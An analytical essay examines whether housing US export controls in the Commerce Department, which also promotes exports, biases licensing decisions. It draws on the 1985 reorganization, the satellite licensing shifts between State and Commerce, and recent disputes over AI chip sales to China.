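# The Commerce Department's two roles in trade promotion and export control

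## What the Commerce Department promotes and what it controls

The United States Department of Commerce helps American companies sell their products abroad. It also decides which foreign sales to prohibit for a large class of sensitive products. Critics argue that having both jobs biases the department toward allowing sales, and they make this criticism most strongly about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips bound for China.

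Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad, for reasons of security or foreign policy. The charge against Commerce is about which department should run these controls. People often confuse it with complaints about who leads the department, what the president wants or what the law permits, which have different remedies. A decision is evidence against keeping the controls at Commerce only if another department, working for the same president under the same law, would have decided differently.

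### One Secretary, two bureaus

The International Trade Administration (ITA) promotes American exports. Its largest unit gives exporters market research, finds them business contacts and raises trade barriers with foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service, in *International Trade Administration* (2025), describes a network of more than 100 export centers in the United States and staff at missions in 80 countries, along with an Advocacy Center that supports American bidders for foreign procurement contracts. The department's American AI Exports Program, which began in 2025, extends the same help to sellers of AI hardware and software. ITA also does some enforcement, mostly against foreign firms that sell goods in the United States at unfairly low prices.

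The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the department's controls on exports of dual-use items, which are products with both civilian and military uses, such as radars and advanced semiconductors. It writes and enforces the rules and issues the licenses. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that need a license, often refused, to receive controlled American goods. Its special agents can make arrests and seize goods about to leave the country illegally, according to the bureau's *BIS leadership and offices*. The State Department controls most weapons exports and keeps a stricter list. The International Trade Administration handled export licensing until the 1980s, when a separate bureau, the forerunner of BIS, took it over.

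The *BIS guiding principles* state that the bureau's "paramount concern is the security of the United States," and count economic security as part of that security. Under this definition, an official can describe a lost sale as a security loss. An older version addressed the trade-off between security and competitiveness more directly, stating that BIS must avoid hurting the international competitiveness of American industry where the security benefit is not appreciable.

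Each bureau has its own under secretary, and both under secretaries answer to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department's *DOO 10-16* (2022) lists the powers that the Secretary delegates to the head of BIS. The first is the authority to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce, from the 1903 act that founded the department, and the third is the export control statute. The Secretary keeps the right to give policy direction on all of them. Under the Commerce Department's order on ITA (2025), the head of the overseas trade service coordinates with the head of BIS on "export administration matters and defense trade advocacy." The Secretary also chairs the committee that plans export promotion across the government and the board that hears appeals on disputed licenses, one step below the President.

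These orders establish that a channel exists, but not what passes through it. Some of it is surely routine, since both bureaus post officers abroad whose work has to be coordinated.

### How a license application moves

A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which follows the timetable in *Part 750* of the export regulations. Within 9 days, BIS checks the application and acts on it alone or refers it to other agencies. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though each can waive review of the types it does not need to see. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must state a legal basis, and one that does not respond in time is treated as having no objection. If the agencies agree, BIS issues the decision. If they disagree,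 the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce civil servant, weighs the recommendations and decides. An agency that objects has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where political appointees vote under a Commerce chair. The case can then go to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and finally to the President. The whole process should take at most 90 days, not counting time spent on steps such as checking the foreign buyer and questioning the applicant.

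Commerce runs the process but does not control every outcome. Defense, State and Energy hold three of the four votes on the Advisory Committee, so they can outvote Commerce if all three object and one of them appeals. A 2–2 tie leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place, so Defense and a single ally cannot overturn a sale the chair has approved.

About 1% of export license applications have traditionally gone to the Operating Committee, and 5% to 10% of the committee's decisions are appealed, according to *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (2021) by Mi-Yong Kim of the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 applications in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025). At Kim's rates, that would mean about 380 disputes and at most about 40 appeals. The real figures are probably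 higher, because Kim also reports a surge of disputes after new rules on the Chinese company Huawei and on military buyers.

Kim chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021 and denies that it routinely ignored the Pentagon. Kim says most of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair departed from the Pentagon's view only when the facts or the rules did not support a denial. This account deserves some skepticism because Kim is judging Kim's own rulings, but it is one of the few descriptions of a closed process by someone who took part in it.

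BIS's control of the paperwork may matter more than the votes. Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO that they lacked ready access to all the information BIS held on the parties to a sale. They sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute procedure, which would get them the information, so a count of Pentagon objections may overstate real disagreement. Defense officials also identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS replied that it did impose conditions on two of the seven, and that on the other five the deleted conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or had no bearing on the transaction. The Defense officials found these few cases while looking up precedents for new ones, so there may be more.

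The Entity List has its own interagency panel, the End-User Review Committee, with the same series of appeals up to the President. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, members must vote on a proposal within 30 days after the chair first circulates it. The chair is a Commerce official, so Commerce has some say over when the 30 days begin.

### The economic aims in the statute

Export control policy would still have to consider economic effects if BIS moved out of the Commerce Department, because Congress wrote economic aims into the governing law. The first paragraph of the statement of policy in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), now section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy," and only so far as they are necessary to protect national security or significantly further foreign policy.

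The stated purposes of export controls include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights, and strengthening the defense industrial base. The last aim can favor either denying or approving a sale, depending on whether the supplier needs the revenue.

Paragraph 3 goes furthest, because it makes competitiveness part of national security rather than a counterweight to it. Its reasoning is that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, which in turn requires American companies to be competitive in global markets. Officials must therefore keep evaluating how export controls affect that competitiveness and apply the findings when they impose controls, "to avoid negatively affecting such leadership." Under paragraph 6, officials should also limit controls that the United States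 imposes alone, which tend to work less well when foreign suppliers offer the same goods.

Paragraph 11 permits officials to use the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it, so they cannot use it to pursue only some of them.

Part of the dual mandate is written into the statute, so those provisions would all still apply if BIS and its dual-use licensing moved to the Defense Department or any other department. It is less clear how much they would constrain officials, because the statute has no formula for weighing the factors it lists. Two officials could fully consider the economic cost of denying the same license, reach opposite decisions, and both comply. This leaves enough latitude in close cases for a department's habits to matter.

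### The charge as an argument

Set out in full, the charge runs like this:

1. One Secretary answers both for export sales and for export denials.
2. The exporters are the department's clients.
3. This shapes staff culture, appointments and close calls.
4. So decisions are more permissive than they would be in another department.

In December 2023, Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) struggles with its security mission because it sits in a department designed to increase exports, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. In the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), Michael McCaul, then the chairman, concluded that BIS had enabled "a virtually unrestricted flow of American technology" to companies under Chinese Communist Party control.

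One Secretary oversees both trade promotion and export control, though calling exporters "clients" is more contestable. BIS counsels them and, under the Commerce Department's 2012 order on the bureau, runs technical advisory committees partly to get industry's input on the cost of controls. Industry also has good reason to stay close to BIS. In *The Agency at the Center of America's Tech Fight With China* (Swanson, 2021), John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that China supplied about a third of the chip industry's revenue.

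But exporters do not seem well served by the department at the moment. According to the law firm Torres Trade Law, the bureau's recent enforcement actions include a $252 million settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials over alleged illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment, and a $95 million penalty against the software firm Cadence. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) finds that the department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid 2026) reports a US-China Business Council survey in which exporters complain of long waits for licenses to sell to China. The council represents companies that want those licenses, so its survey is not neutral. Heavy fines are also compatible with loose rules, since a department can punish violations severely while permitting a great deal. Still, a critic who says that Commerce treats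 exporters as customers has to account for penalties this large.

The best statement of the charge about staff culture comes from Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who favors tighter controls. Scissors told Swanson that industry had captured BIS without bribery. The officials had been "trained for 30 years to think that exports are good for America," and so did not want to restrict them. Kim disagrees, saying that Commerce's role is not to advocate for industry at the expense of security and that it votes to deny wherever the harm is clear. In less direct cases, Kim says, Commerce contributes its knowledge of the economic consequences, for instance that a foreign competitor would fill the order anyway. Both accounts place Commerce's distinctive influence in the unclear cases, but they differ over whether that influence is bias or expertise.

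Recent turnover at BIS offers a rough check on Scissors's theory. If the leniency came from veteran officials' attitudes, BIS should have become tougher as they left. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake Up*, describe an exodus of longtime officials and advise exporters to show licensing officers how a sale serves the administration's priorities. They think the department may be open to reconsidering which exports it should control at all. These expectations don't fit the theory, though two trade lawyers writing for clients are thin evidence.

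Appointments are harder to interpret. In early 2021 some China hawks resisted Kevin Wolf, an early contender to lead BIS, because he had represented industry since leaving the bureau. Some of those who wanted a fundamental change pushed instead for James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military. The dispute, as Swanson reported it, is equally consistent with the idea that people friendly to industry have an advantage at Commerce and the idea that the person in charge matters more than the department.

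The argument's conclusion, that Commerce is "more permissive than elsewhere," needs the most support. Most of the evidence for it, including McCaul's verdict, shows only how much BIS allows, not how much another department would allow. Even if Commerce is more permissive, that alone wouldn't show that it decides wrongly, because a stricter department might be too strict by the standard Congress wrote into ECRA.

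### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation for export control decisions is the president's policy. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the authority to the president, who must exercise it "primarily through Commerce," according to a legal opinion in the Congressional Record (2026). If the president wants a sale, it will go ahead whichever department administers the controls. If this explanation is right, departments that don't promote trade should favor the same decisions as Commerce, and decisions should change when presidents do.

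Within a week in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made statements that support both sides of the argument over whether Commerce is to blame for weak chip controls. On November 13 he said that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favored putting Megaspeed, a company in the middle of a dispute over Nvidia's AI chips, on an export control list, as the Associated Press reported in *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). "Commerce has the pen," he added, a remark also reported in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026). This account sets three departments against Commerce. On November 20, however, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports to China*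 (2026). On that larger question, there is no sign that Treasury would have been stricter than Commerce. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) blames the administration's willingness to relax the chip rules, rather than the department that carries it out.

Another possible cause is the Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials describe his tenure as one of "chaos" and "micromanaging" and say the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. If Lutnick is the cause, decisions should differ under other Secretaries serving the same president, and the files should show him overruling BIS staff. This explanation is not fully separate from the placement of export control in Commerce. Presidents often choose people from business to run the department,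 so moving export control elsewhere would also change the kind of person who oversees it.

If weak legal powers were the problem, we would instead see officials in every department wanting to act and finding no rule to act under. A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data center abroad imports no chips, so controls on shipping chips may not cover it. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule that covers some of these arrangements, which the law firm Wiley called long-awaited in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Such gaps can come from Congress or from BIS. A gap in the statute would hamper any department, but if BIS could have written a rule earlier, the delay is evidence about BIS or about whoever told it to wait.

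The last rival explanation is understaffing, which can block sales by delaying licenses and also let sales continue by delaying Entity List entries. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published on the Senate Banking Committee's site (2026), raises concerns about staffing, enforcement and slow rulemaking, and cites press reports of dysfunction and low morale. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the administration's drive to sell AI chips abroad also ran into trouble inside the bureau. If the bureau's placement in Commerce made it lenient, approvals should be fast and restrictions slow. Where both are slow, staffing or management is the likelier cause.

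The most direct evidence of how the choice of department affects export control decisions is a written record of what Defense, State or Energy recommended in a case that Commerce decided the other way. This evidence is limited, because an agency that only advises can recommend denial with little pressure from exporters and their members of Congress, who complain to Commerce instead. The same agency would face that pressure if it made the final decision. Products that have moved between departments provide a better test, and the two large groups of these are communications satellites and firearms.

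## How Congress kept export control in Commerce in the 1980s

Before responsibility for licensing satellite or firearms exports moved between departments, Congress considered taking the whole dual-use licensing system out of Commerce. After years of argument, it left the system there but gave export control its own under secretary, separate from trade promotion.

### Licensing inside the trade promotion agency

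The United States has controlled civilian exports under a standing law since 1949. When Congress rewrote that law in 1979, the Heritage Foundation's *The Export Administration Act (S.737 - H.R.4034)* noted congressional interest in combining all foreign trade responsibilities in Commerce or in a new trade department. Commerce's International Trade Administration (ITA), which opened in 1980, ran both export promotion and the office that licensed dual-use exports.

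Export control was secondary to trade promotion at Commerce. The highest official who worked only on export control was a deputy assistant secretary, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985). Heritage, a conservative think tank that wanted export control out of Commerce, put trade promotion at as much as 90% of ITA's resources. Official figures show a slightly smaller imbalance. A July 1985 memo from the White House budget office, in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration (6 of 6)*, lists $113.3 million for export promotion that year and $24.6 million for export control, so promotion received 82% of the combined total.

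Critics feared that Soviet buyers were getting American technology through this office. Heritage's best-known case involved VAX computers that went to South Africa, as the paperwork stated, and then through West Germany and Sweden to the Soviet Union. The Senate Banking Committee's June 1983 report, now in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration (3 of 6)*, gave another example. Polamco, a company owned by the Polish government but incorporated in the United States, got information on several American defense systems through an employee of a defense contractor.

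The Polamco and VAX cases are weak evidence for judging Commerce. Polamco was espionage, and no licensing office would have caught it. The VAX case is a little more relevant because Pentagon reviewers might have been more suspicious of the South African buyer, though that is a guess.

The distribution license let an exporter make repeated shipments of controlled goods without a separate license for each one. For several years Commerce stopped auditing the companies that held these licenses, although its last audit had found over 100 violations by a single company. In January 1984, after resuming audits, it issued strict new rules. It revised them in September, and the Heritage Foundation complained that Commerce had given in to nearly every objection from exporters. Commerce promised about 100 audits a year and expected to have well over 1,000 licenses outstanding, so each holder could expect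 an audit about once a decade.

Although this looks like the behavior the critics describe, Congress also liked these licenses. The Banking Committee, whose bill was the tougher of the two in Congress, endorsed the distribution license and urged wide use of licenses that cover many shipments. The 1985 law directed officials to prefer such licenses wherever possible. Another department would have had to issue them too, though it might have audited them more often.

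Some of the other failures had little to do with Commerce's interest in promoting exports. Many licensing officials lacked the security clearances to read intelligence about the applications they reviewed. Commerce had assigned one person to enforce the 1980 embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union. Its investigators could not carry guns or serve warrants. Heritage presents these problems as signs that export control was a low priority, and they may be, but they would have hampered even officials who wanted to be strict.

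### Garn's Office of Strategic Trade

Senator Jake Garn, a Republican from Utah, first introduced a bill to create an independent Office of Strategic Trade on April 24, 1980 (Congressional Record, 1980). He tried again in February 1983 with 18 cosponsors, including the Republican John Tower and the Democrats William Proxmire and Sam Nunn. The office would have taken over primary responsibility for export administration, and its director would have sat on the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. The bill would also have tightened export controls, and some of its supporters may have cared more about that than about which agency ran them.

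Garn's most useful witness was Theodore Thau, a former senior official in Commerce's own licensing office. Thau told the Banking Committee that the department had always had a conflict of interest between promoting and controlling exports, that the conflict kept it from controlling them properly, and that the remedy was an independent agency. His experience inside the department makes this stronger evidence than a rival department's complaint, but it is still one person's judgment. Arthur Downey, another former Commerce official, had been responsible for the whole control process, and by March 1983 he was testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby. Downey (1983), in *Extension and Revision of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, presented the Chamber as an opponent of artificial barriers to trade. He discussed controls imposed for foreign policy reasons, not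 Garn's proposed office, so his testimony does not rebut Thau's.

Opponents of the new agency feared it would become a tool of the Pentagon. Heritage replied that government agencies are quick to show their independence. It added that the new agency would at first draw its staff from Commerce's licensing office, so any leftover loyalty would be to Commerce.

The second reply is also a problem for Heritage's own case. If officials keep their old loyalties when they move, a new agency with the same staff would start with the habits Garn was trying to escape. The case for moving export control would then have to rest on changes at the top, such as the director's seat on the National Security Council, or on staff turnover over many years. Heritage did make the first of these arguments, saying that presidents had lacked good high-level advice when they decided on the grain embargo and on controls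 over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

The proposal stalled even in the Banking Committee, which Garn chaired. The committee found "considerable merit" in the idea but put off action until the administration explained how such an office could work. Its bill ordered the President, even if he opposed the office, to submit a detailed plan written as though Congress had already decided to create it. For the meantime, the committee proposed three smaller changes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would run export control and have no role in export promotion, because combining the two created at least "the appearance of a conflict of interests." The Customs Service, then part of the Treasury, would take over enforcement. The Pentagon would get its own export control agency to organize its reviews of license applications.

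The Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, from September 1983, had already named a new under secretary within Commerce as an alternative to its ideal, a separate agency.

### Why the proposal failed

The Reagan administration did not want the change. The budget office negotiated with the Senate for the administration from the fall of 1983. Its director, David Stockman, told Reagan in a July 1985 memo that one of the office's four main aims was to keep the existing licensing and enforcement arrangements. The other three concerned the President's power to break existing export contracts, the reach of American controls abroad, and provisions on South Africa and nuclear exports.

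The House did not help Garn either, since its bill mainly favored commercial interests. Exporters complained that sudden embargoes had given American companies a reputation as unreliable suppliers. Many in Congress shared this complaint, which a stricter agency would not have addressed.

The two chambers could not agree, and their negotiations collapsed in the last hours of the 1984 session. The 1979 act had expired that March. Reagan kept the controls running under emergency powers, but the administration was eager to return to an ordinary statute. In 1985 both chambers passed a bill by voice vote that took most of its provisions from the stalled ones. Commerce's section-by-section summary of the bill does not mention an Office of Strategic Trade or a plan for one.

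Garn's proposal lost because the administration preferred the status quo, the House had other priorities, and everyone had more urgent disputes. I would not read its defeat as a judgment that Commerce was the right department for export control. Nobody in these records showed that the department was free of the conflict Thau described.

### The 1985 compromise

Reagan signed the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* on July 12. It gave Commerce an Under Secretary for Export Administration, with two assistant secretaries, effective October 1, 1986. In his signing statement, Reagan regretted that Congress had prescribed new administrative arrangements that made the program harder to manage.

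Congress divided enforcement between Commerce and Customs, although Commerce's inspector general had concluded in 1983 that one agency could do the job as well as two, or better. The Banking Committee had argued that Commerce would need hundreds more people to do work that Customs was already doing. The final law gave Customs the lead in investigations overseas and gave Commerce's agents the power to make arrests, execute warrants and carry firearms. It capped Customs' spending on this work at $12 million in 1985, which was still more than the $8.7 million for Commerce's own enforcement.

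The Pentagon got an export control office under its policy chief and the right to see new rules on national security controls before Commerce issued them, but not the power to issue licenses.

Other parts of the law loosened the controls. If a controlled product was also available from foreign suppliers, the President had up to 18 months to persuade other governments to cut off the supply. If he failed, Commerce had to stop requiring a license on national security grounds. This rule would have bound any department in charge of licensing, but a new office in Commerce would gather the evidence on foreign supply, which gave the department a good deal of influence over how often the license requirement was lifted.

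### What the separation changed

The Bureau of Export Administration became a separate agency within Commerce on October 1, 1987, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Its head had the same rank as the head of trade promotion, who no longer had authority over export control. If licensing had suffered because trade promotion officials outranked the licensing staff and controlled their budget, the split should have helped.

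Congress authorized $29.4 million for export control in 1986, up 19% in a year, while the figure for promotion stayed flat. The administration also asked for 74 more enforcement positions. Export control had not yet been split from ITA, so being part of ITA did not make neglect inevitable.

The Secretary of Commerce was still in charge of both bureaus. The 1985 provision, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Administrative and regulatory authority* (2014), has the under secretary carry out "all functions of the Secretary" under the act. A Secretary who wanted a sale approved had to persuade one more senior official, but that official worked for the Secretary. Even Heritage expected the new post to reduce the conflict of interest only partly.

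The split's effect on licensing decisions is hard to measure because the same law also shortened the deadlines for many applications, dropped controls on simpler goods going to allies and added the rule on foreign supply. Any rise or fall in approvals after 1987 could have come from those changes.

Some critics, including the law professor Jere Morehead, thought Congress had misdiagnosed the problem. In *Export Controls: Who's Policing the Enforcers?*, Morehead blamed the division of export control among Commerce, State and Defense, and argued that the 1985 amendments had not dealt with it. Morehead wanted a single independent agency, which others have proposed several times since. On this view, moving Commerce's share of the work to another department would not be enough, because the work would still be divided.

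The clearest clash between departments in these years was over the Pentagon's right to review sales to non-communist countries, the route the VAX computers had taken. Reagan ordered a larger role for the Pentagon early in 1984. According to Heritage, Commerce resisted and the order had no effect, so he had to issue another. By July 1985 the new review procedures were in place, with the National Security Council overseeing them.

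In this case, every department was under the same president and the same law, and it mattered which one held the licensing power, at least for some months. Commerce resisted the order to enlarge Defense's role, which Defense would hardly have done in its place. But departments generally dislike sharing their powers, so Commerce's resistance may not have come from its interest in exports. The president also got his way without moving export control out of Commerce.

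### The 2002 renaming

The bureau kept its original name until April 18, 2002, when a departmental order renamed it the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Export Administration Act had lapsed again in August 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, and the controls were again in force under emergency powers. Congress did not write the new title into permanent law until ECRA. Counsel Stack's *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security* reproduces the provision.

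The official explanation of the new name said the bureau's services included defense trade advocacy, which means helping American defense companies win sales abroad. In 1983 the Banking Committee had wanted to keep the head of export control out of export promotion altogether.

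## Communications satellites, moved to Commerce, to State and back

The State Department and the Commerce Department have each licensed exports of commercial communications satellites twice. Each move between them also changed the legal regime, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of department mattered, even though the satellites themselves changed less than the rules did.

| Period | Licensing department | Launches from China |
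|---|---|---|
| Until October 1992 | State | Allowed from 1988; from 1989 only with a presidential waiver |
| October 1992 to October 1996 | Commerce for simpler satellites, State for the rest | Presidential waiver |
| October 1996 to March 1999 | Commerce | Presidential waiver |
| March 1999 to November 2014 | State | Presidential waiver with a detailed report to Congress |
| Since November 2014 | Commerce for most | Prohibited |

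### Why satellite makers wanted Commerce

State treated satellites as munitions. GAO told the Senate in September 1998 that the arms export law let State refuse a sale without regard to the economic cost, while Commerce's law required officials to weigh that cost. State had no clear deadlines, could reject an application with little explanation, and had to notify Congress of every satellite export. Commerce had deadlines and gave exporters more explanation of its decisions.

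President George H. W. Bush ordered dual-use items off the Munitions List in 1990, unless their removal would jeopardize significant security interests. Export control of the simpler satellites moved to Commerce in October 1992. State kept control of any satellite with at least one of nine militarily sensitive features, such as encryption or resistance to jamming.

Some companies soon lost business because of this division. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China over missile-related sales to Pakistan, which affected seven planned launches of American satellites, according to the Cox Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* (1999). The committee, a House panel led by the Republican Christopher Cox, had five Republicans and four Democrats. Satellites under Commerce's control could still go to China for launch, while those under State's could not. GAO lists this as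 one of the differences between the two legal systems, so a Commerce official applying State's rules would presumably have refused the exports too.

### The 1996 transfer

Part of the pressure for a full transfer came from the government's trade promotion effort. In 1993 Commerce Secretary Ron Brown chaired the committee that coordinates export promotion across agencies. The law that created the committee did not expressly give it a role in export control, but Brown used it to review export controls. Its September 1993 report discussed them in a chapter called "Regulatory Obstacles to Exports" and committed the administration to speeding the transfer of satellites to Commerce. The Cox Committee noted that the report mentioned many consultations with exporters but no security analysis by the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

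This is much better evidence than an organization chart that trade promotion influenced export control. But Brown was not working against the president. The same report quoted Bill Clinton as saying that he ran for office partly to adapt export controls to the post-Cold War world.

In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher, following the findings of an interagency group, agreed to narrow State's authority over satellites but would not give it up. The heads of Hughes, Loral and Lockheed Martin, three of the companies that wanted the change, told Clinton in a letter that month that State's licensing put them at a disadvantage abroad. Commerce appealed to the National Security Council and the president.

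By March 1996 the departments had reached a deal. Commerce would license all commercial communications satellites, but it could deny exports to any destination on broad security or foreign policy grounds, and the reviewing agencies would settle disputes by majority vote instead of leaving them to the Commerce chair. In a White House memo, *Export Control Reform*, Stern (1996) told Clinton that some in Congress would accuse him of favoring business over security, but that the Pentagon's support "should blunt such attack." In *Satellite Exports*, under the headline "Nobody Was Overruled," Christopher (1998) later disputed the story that Commerce had beaten him.

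State and Commerce disagreed under the same president, at least for a while. But, as in the 1984 dispute over the Pentagon's reviews, they disagreed about which department should have the power, not about a particular export.

The deal weakened the Defense Department even with the majority vote. Officials told GAO that State had routinely deferred to Defense when Defense raised a security concern. Under Commerce, Defense had to win over a majority of the five agencies or appeal, ultimately to the cabinet-level review board, which no case had reached since 1988.

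None of this could have led to more approvals, because as of September 1998 neither department had ever denied a license for a satellite launch. If the choice of department made a difference, it was in the conditions attached to the licenses and in how well those conditions were enforced.

### Three failed launches

Chinese Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in December 1992, January 1995 and February 1996. Each time, the manufacturers helped investigate and in doing so gave Chinese engineers information on improving the rockets. Rockets were always under State's export controls, whichever department had licensed the satellite.

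Hughes built the first satellite, and State licensed its export on the condition that Hughes give China no help with its rockets. Hughes engineers blamed the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during ascent, and discussed its weaknesses with the Chinese. Monitors from the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), the Pentagon's export control office, attended the meetings. Hughes claimed that a monitor had approved each disclosure, and its records partly support this, according to the Cox Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999). The monitor doubted that he had approved them, and he had no authority to do so.

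The 1995 satellite, also from Hughes, had a Commerce license. In March of that year, Hughes and Commerce officials agreed that any data that could improve the rocket would need State's permission. In April, Hughes presented charts on the fairing's defects, and a Commerce licensing officer cleared them for release without consulting State or Defense. He told the committee that he had thought the fairing was part of the satellite, and acknowledged that the decision was a mistake. Commerce's 1994 license covered the satellite but not improvements to the rocket, although The Space Review gives a more favorable account in which Commerce determined that the license covered the analysis.

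A Chinese rocket carrying a Loral satellite crashed on February 15, 1996, according to *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2019). The Cox Committee recounts that insurers demanded an independent review of China's investigation, and that the Chinese launch company invited a Loral executive to chair the review. Engineers from Loral and Hughes took part and helped identify a fault in the guidance system. Both companies knew they needed a license from State, but neither applied for one. Government officials found out from an article in a trade publication.

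The Loral affair, which members of Congress blamed on the looser controls, began months before the full transfer to Commerce took effect that October. Loral also never applied for a license for the conduct at issue, so the case doesn't show how lenient the licensing office was.

The military harm was also disputed. Officials agreed that Hughes's advice on the fairing could help only with reliability, not range or accuracy, and China's deployed missiles did not use fairings. The committee worried more about Loral's advice on guidance and what Chinese engineers had learned about diagnosing failures, which they could apply to missiles.

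### What the Cox Committee concluded about Commerce

The Cox Committee's unanimous report, *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), concluded in its overview that dividing satellite licensing between Commerce and State had "permitted the loss of U.S. technology" and that Congress had been right to reverse the 1996 transfer. This is strictly a finding against divided responsibility, which either department could have ended by taking over all satellite licensing.

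The committee had evidence against Commerce in particular. For nearly three years after the 1992 transfer, Commerce's licenses did not require Pentagon monitors at launches in China, and three launches went unmonitored. State's license for the 1992 launch had required them. The committee also thought State would almost certainly have stopped the 1995 disclosure if Commerce had consulted it.

I think the monitoring gap is the stronger of these two points, because it was a standing practice rather than one official's error. But monitors were present in 1993, under a State Department license, and Hughes still passed on information about the fairing.

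In a 1991 case unrelated to satellites, Commerce removed the license requirement for certain Garrett jet engines without consulting State or Defense. China then sought the technology to produce them, and Commerce was ready to approve the transfer until the American embassy in Beijing alerted the Pentagon, which stopped it. This case is the strongest evidence in the report that it matters which department controls export licensing, because two departments under one president wanted opposite outcomes on a specific export.

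Commerce could also keep other departments out by deciding that a product needed no license at all. Exporters asked it to classify 3,374 products in 1997, and it referred 22 of the requests to State. The following year it referred 4 of 3,191. Many of these products were surely harmless, so the low referral rate does not show that Commerce made many errors. But if Commerce wrongly told a company that it needed no license, no other agency would review the decision.

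The committee also criticized the loosening of controls on powerful computers. China had almost none of these American machines in 1996 and more than 600 by the end of 1998. I doubt moving the licensing office would have prevented the loosening, because Clinton had announced the policy himself, and a Pentagon official recalled that his counterpart on the Joint Staff had concerns but considered the risks "not unreasonable."

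The committee found that Hughes had not applied for State licenses in 1993 and 1995 because it expected a long wait and a probable refusal. This is perhaps the most telling evidence about State, since it shows that Hughes, at least, believed the choice of department mattered.

### Congress returns satellites to State

In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes, and that Clinton had nonetheless approved a waiver in February that let another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, launch from China. It added that Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1997. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) opened its own investigation.

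The waiver had little to do with Commerce's role, because the sanctions law required the president to approve every such launch whichever department issued the license. Congress still moved the licensing back to State in a defense bill that Clinton signed on October 17, 1998, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* (1998). The change took effect the following March.

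The same law required each license to have a technology protection plan approved by the Secretary of Defense and an encryption plan approved by the National Security Agency. The president also had to send Congress a detailed justification with any waiver for a launch in China. These requirements would have made licensing stricter even if Congress had left it at Commerce.

American satellites soon stopped going to China. The Congressional Research Service's *China* records no waivers after Chinasat-8 and no commercial launches in China since 2000, as of 2003, and notes that missile sanctions had barred satellite exports to China since September 2001. It is hard to say how much the move to State contributed. In 1993, satellites on Commerce's list had escaped similar sanctions, so satellites kept on that list might have escaped the new ones too.

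### Did State's control cost the industry its lead?

Satellite makers have long argued that State's rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), drove customers to Europe. American companies lost market share after 1999, but estimates of the loss vary widely. One industry association put the American share at 75% in 1995 and 25% in 2005, as Issue Number One (2012) reported. Another put the 2005 share at 41%, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). A think tank estimated that the share fell from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50%, according to Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006).

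The best evidence for the industry's claim may be a 2001 study of new orders. It found that the American share fell 30 percentage points to 45% in 2000 and attributed the drop mainly to the stricter controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* (2001). The timing fits, since State had taken over the year before. However, TerraDaily (2001) reports that California's manufacturers won 13 orders and their European competitors won 16, so each order accounted for more than three percentage points. It also lists European competition as a major cause.

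The most thorough challenge is Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), which covers a longer period than earlier studies. By 2009 the American share was returning to its earlier level. In 2013, with State still in charge, it reached 69%, the highest in data going back to 1996. The industry might have done better under Commerce, but it had not permanently lost its lead.

Hoffner also points out that the usual statistics count revenue in the year of launch, typically at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from the first years of State's control therefore came from satellites that customers had ordered before State took over. This objection does not apply to the 2001 study, which counted orders.

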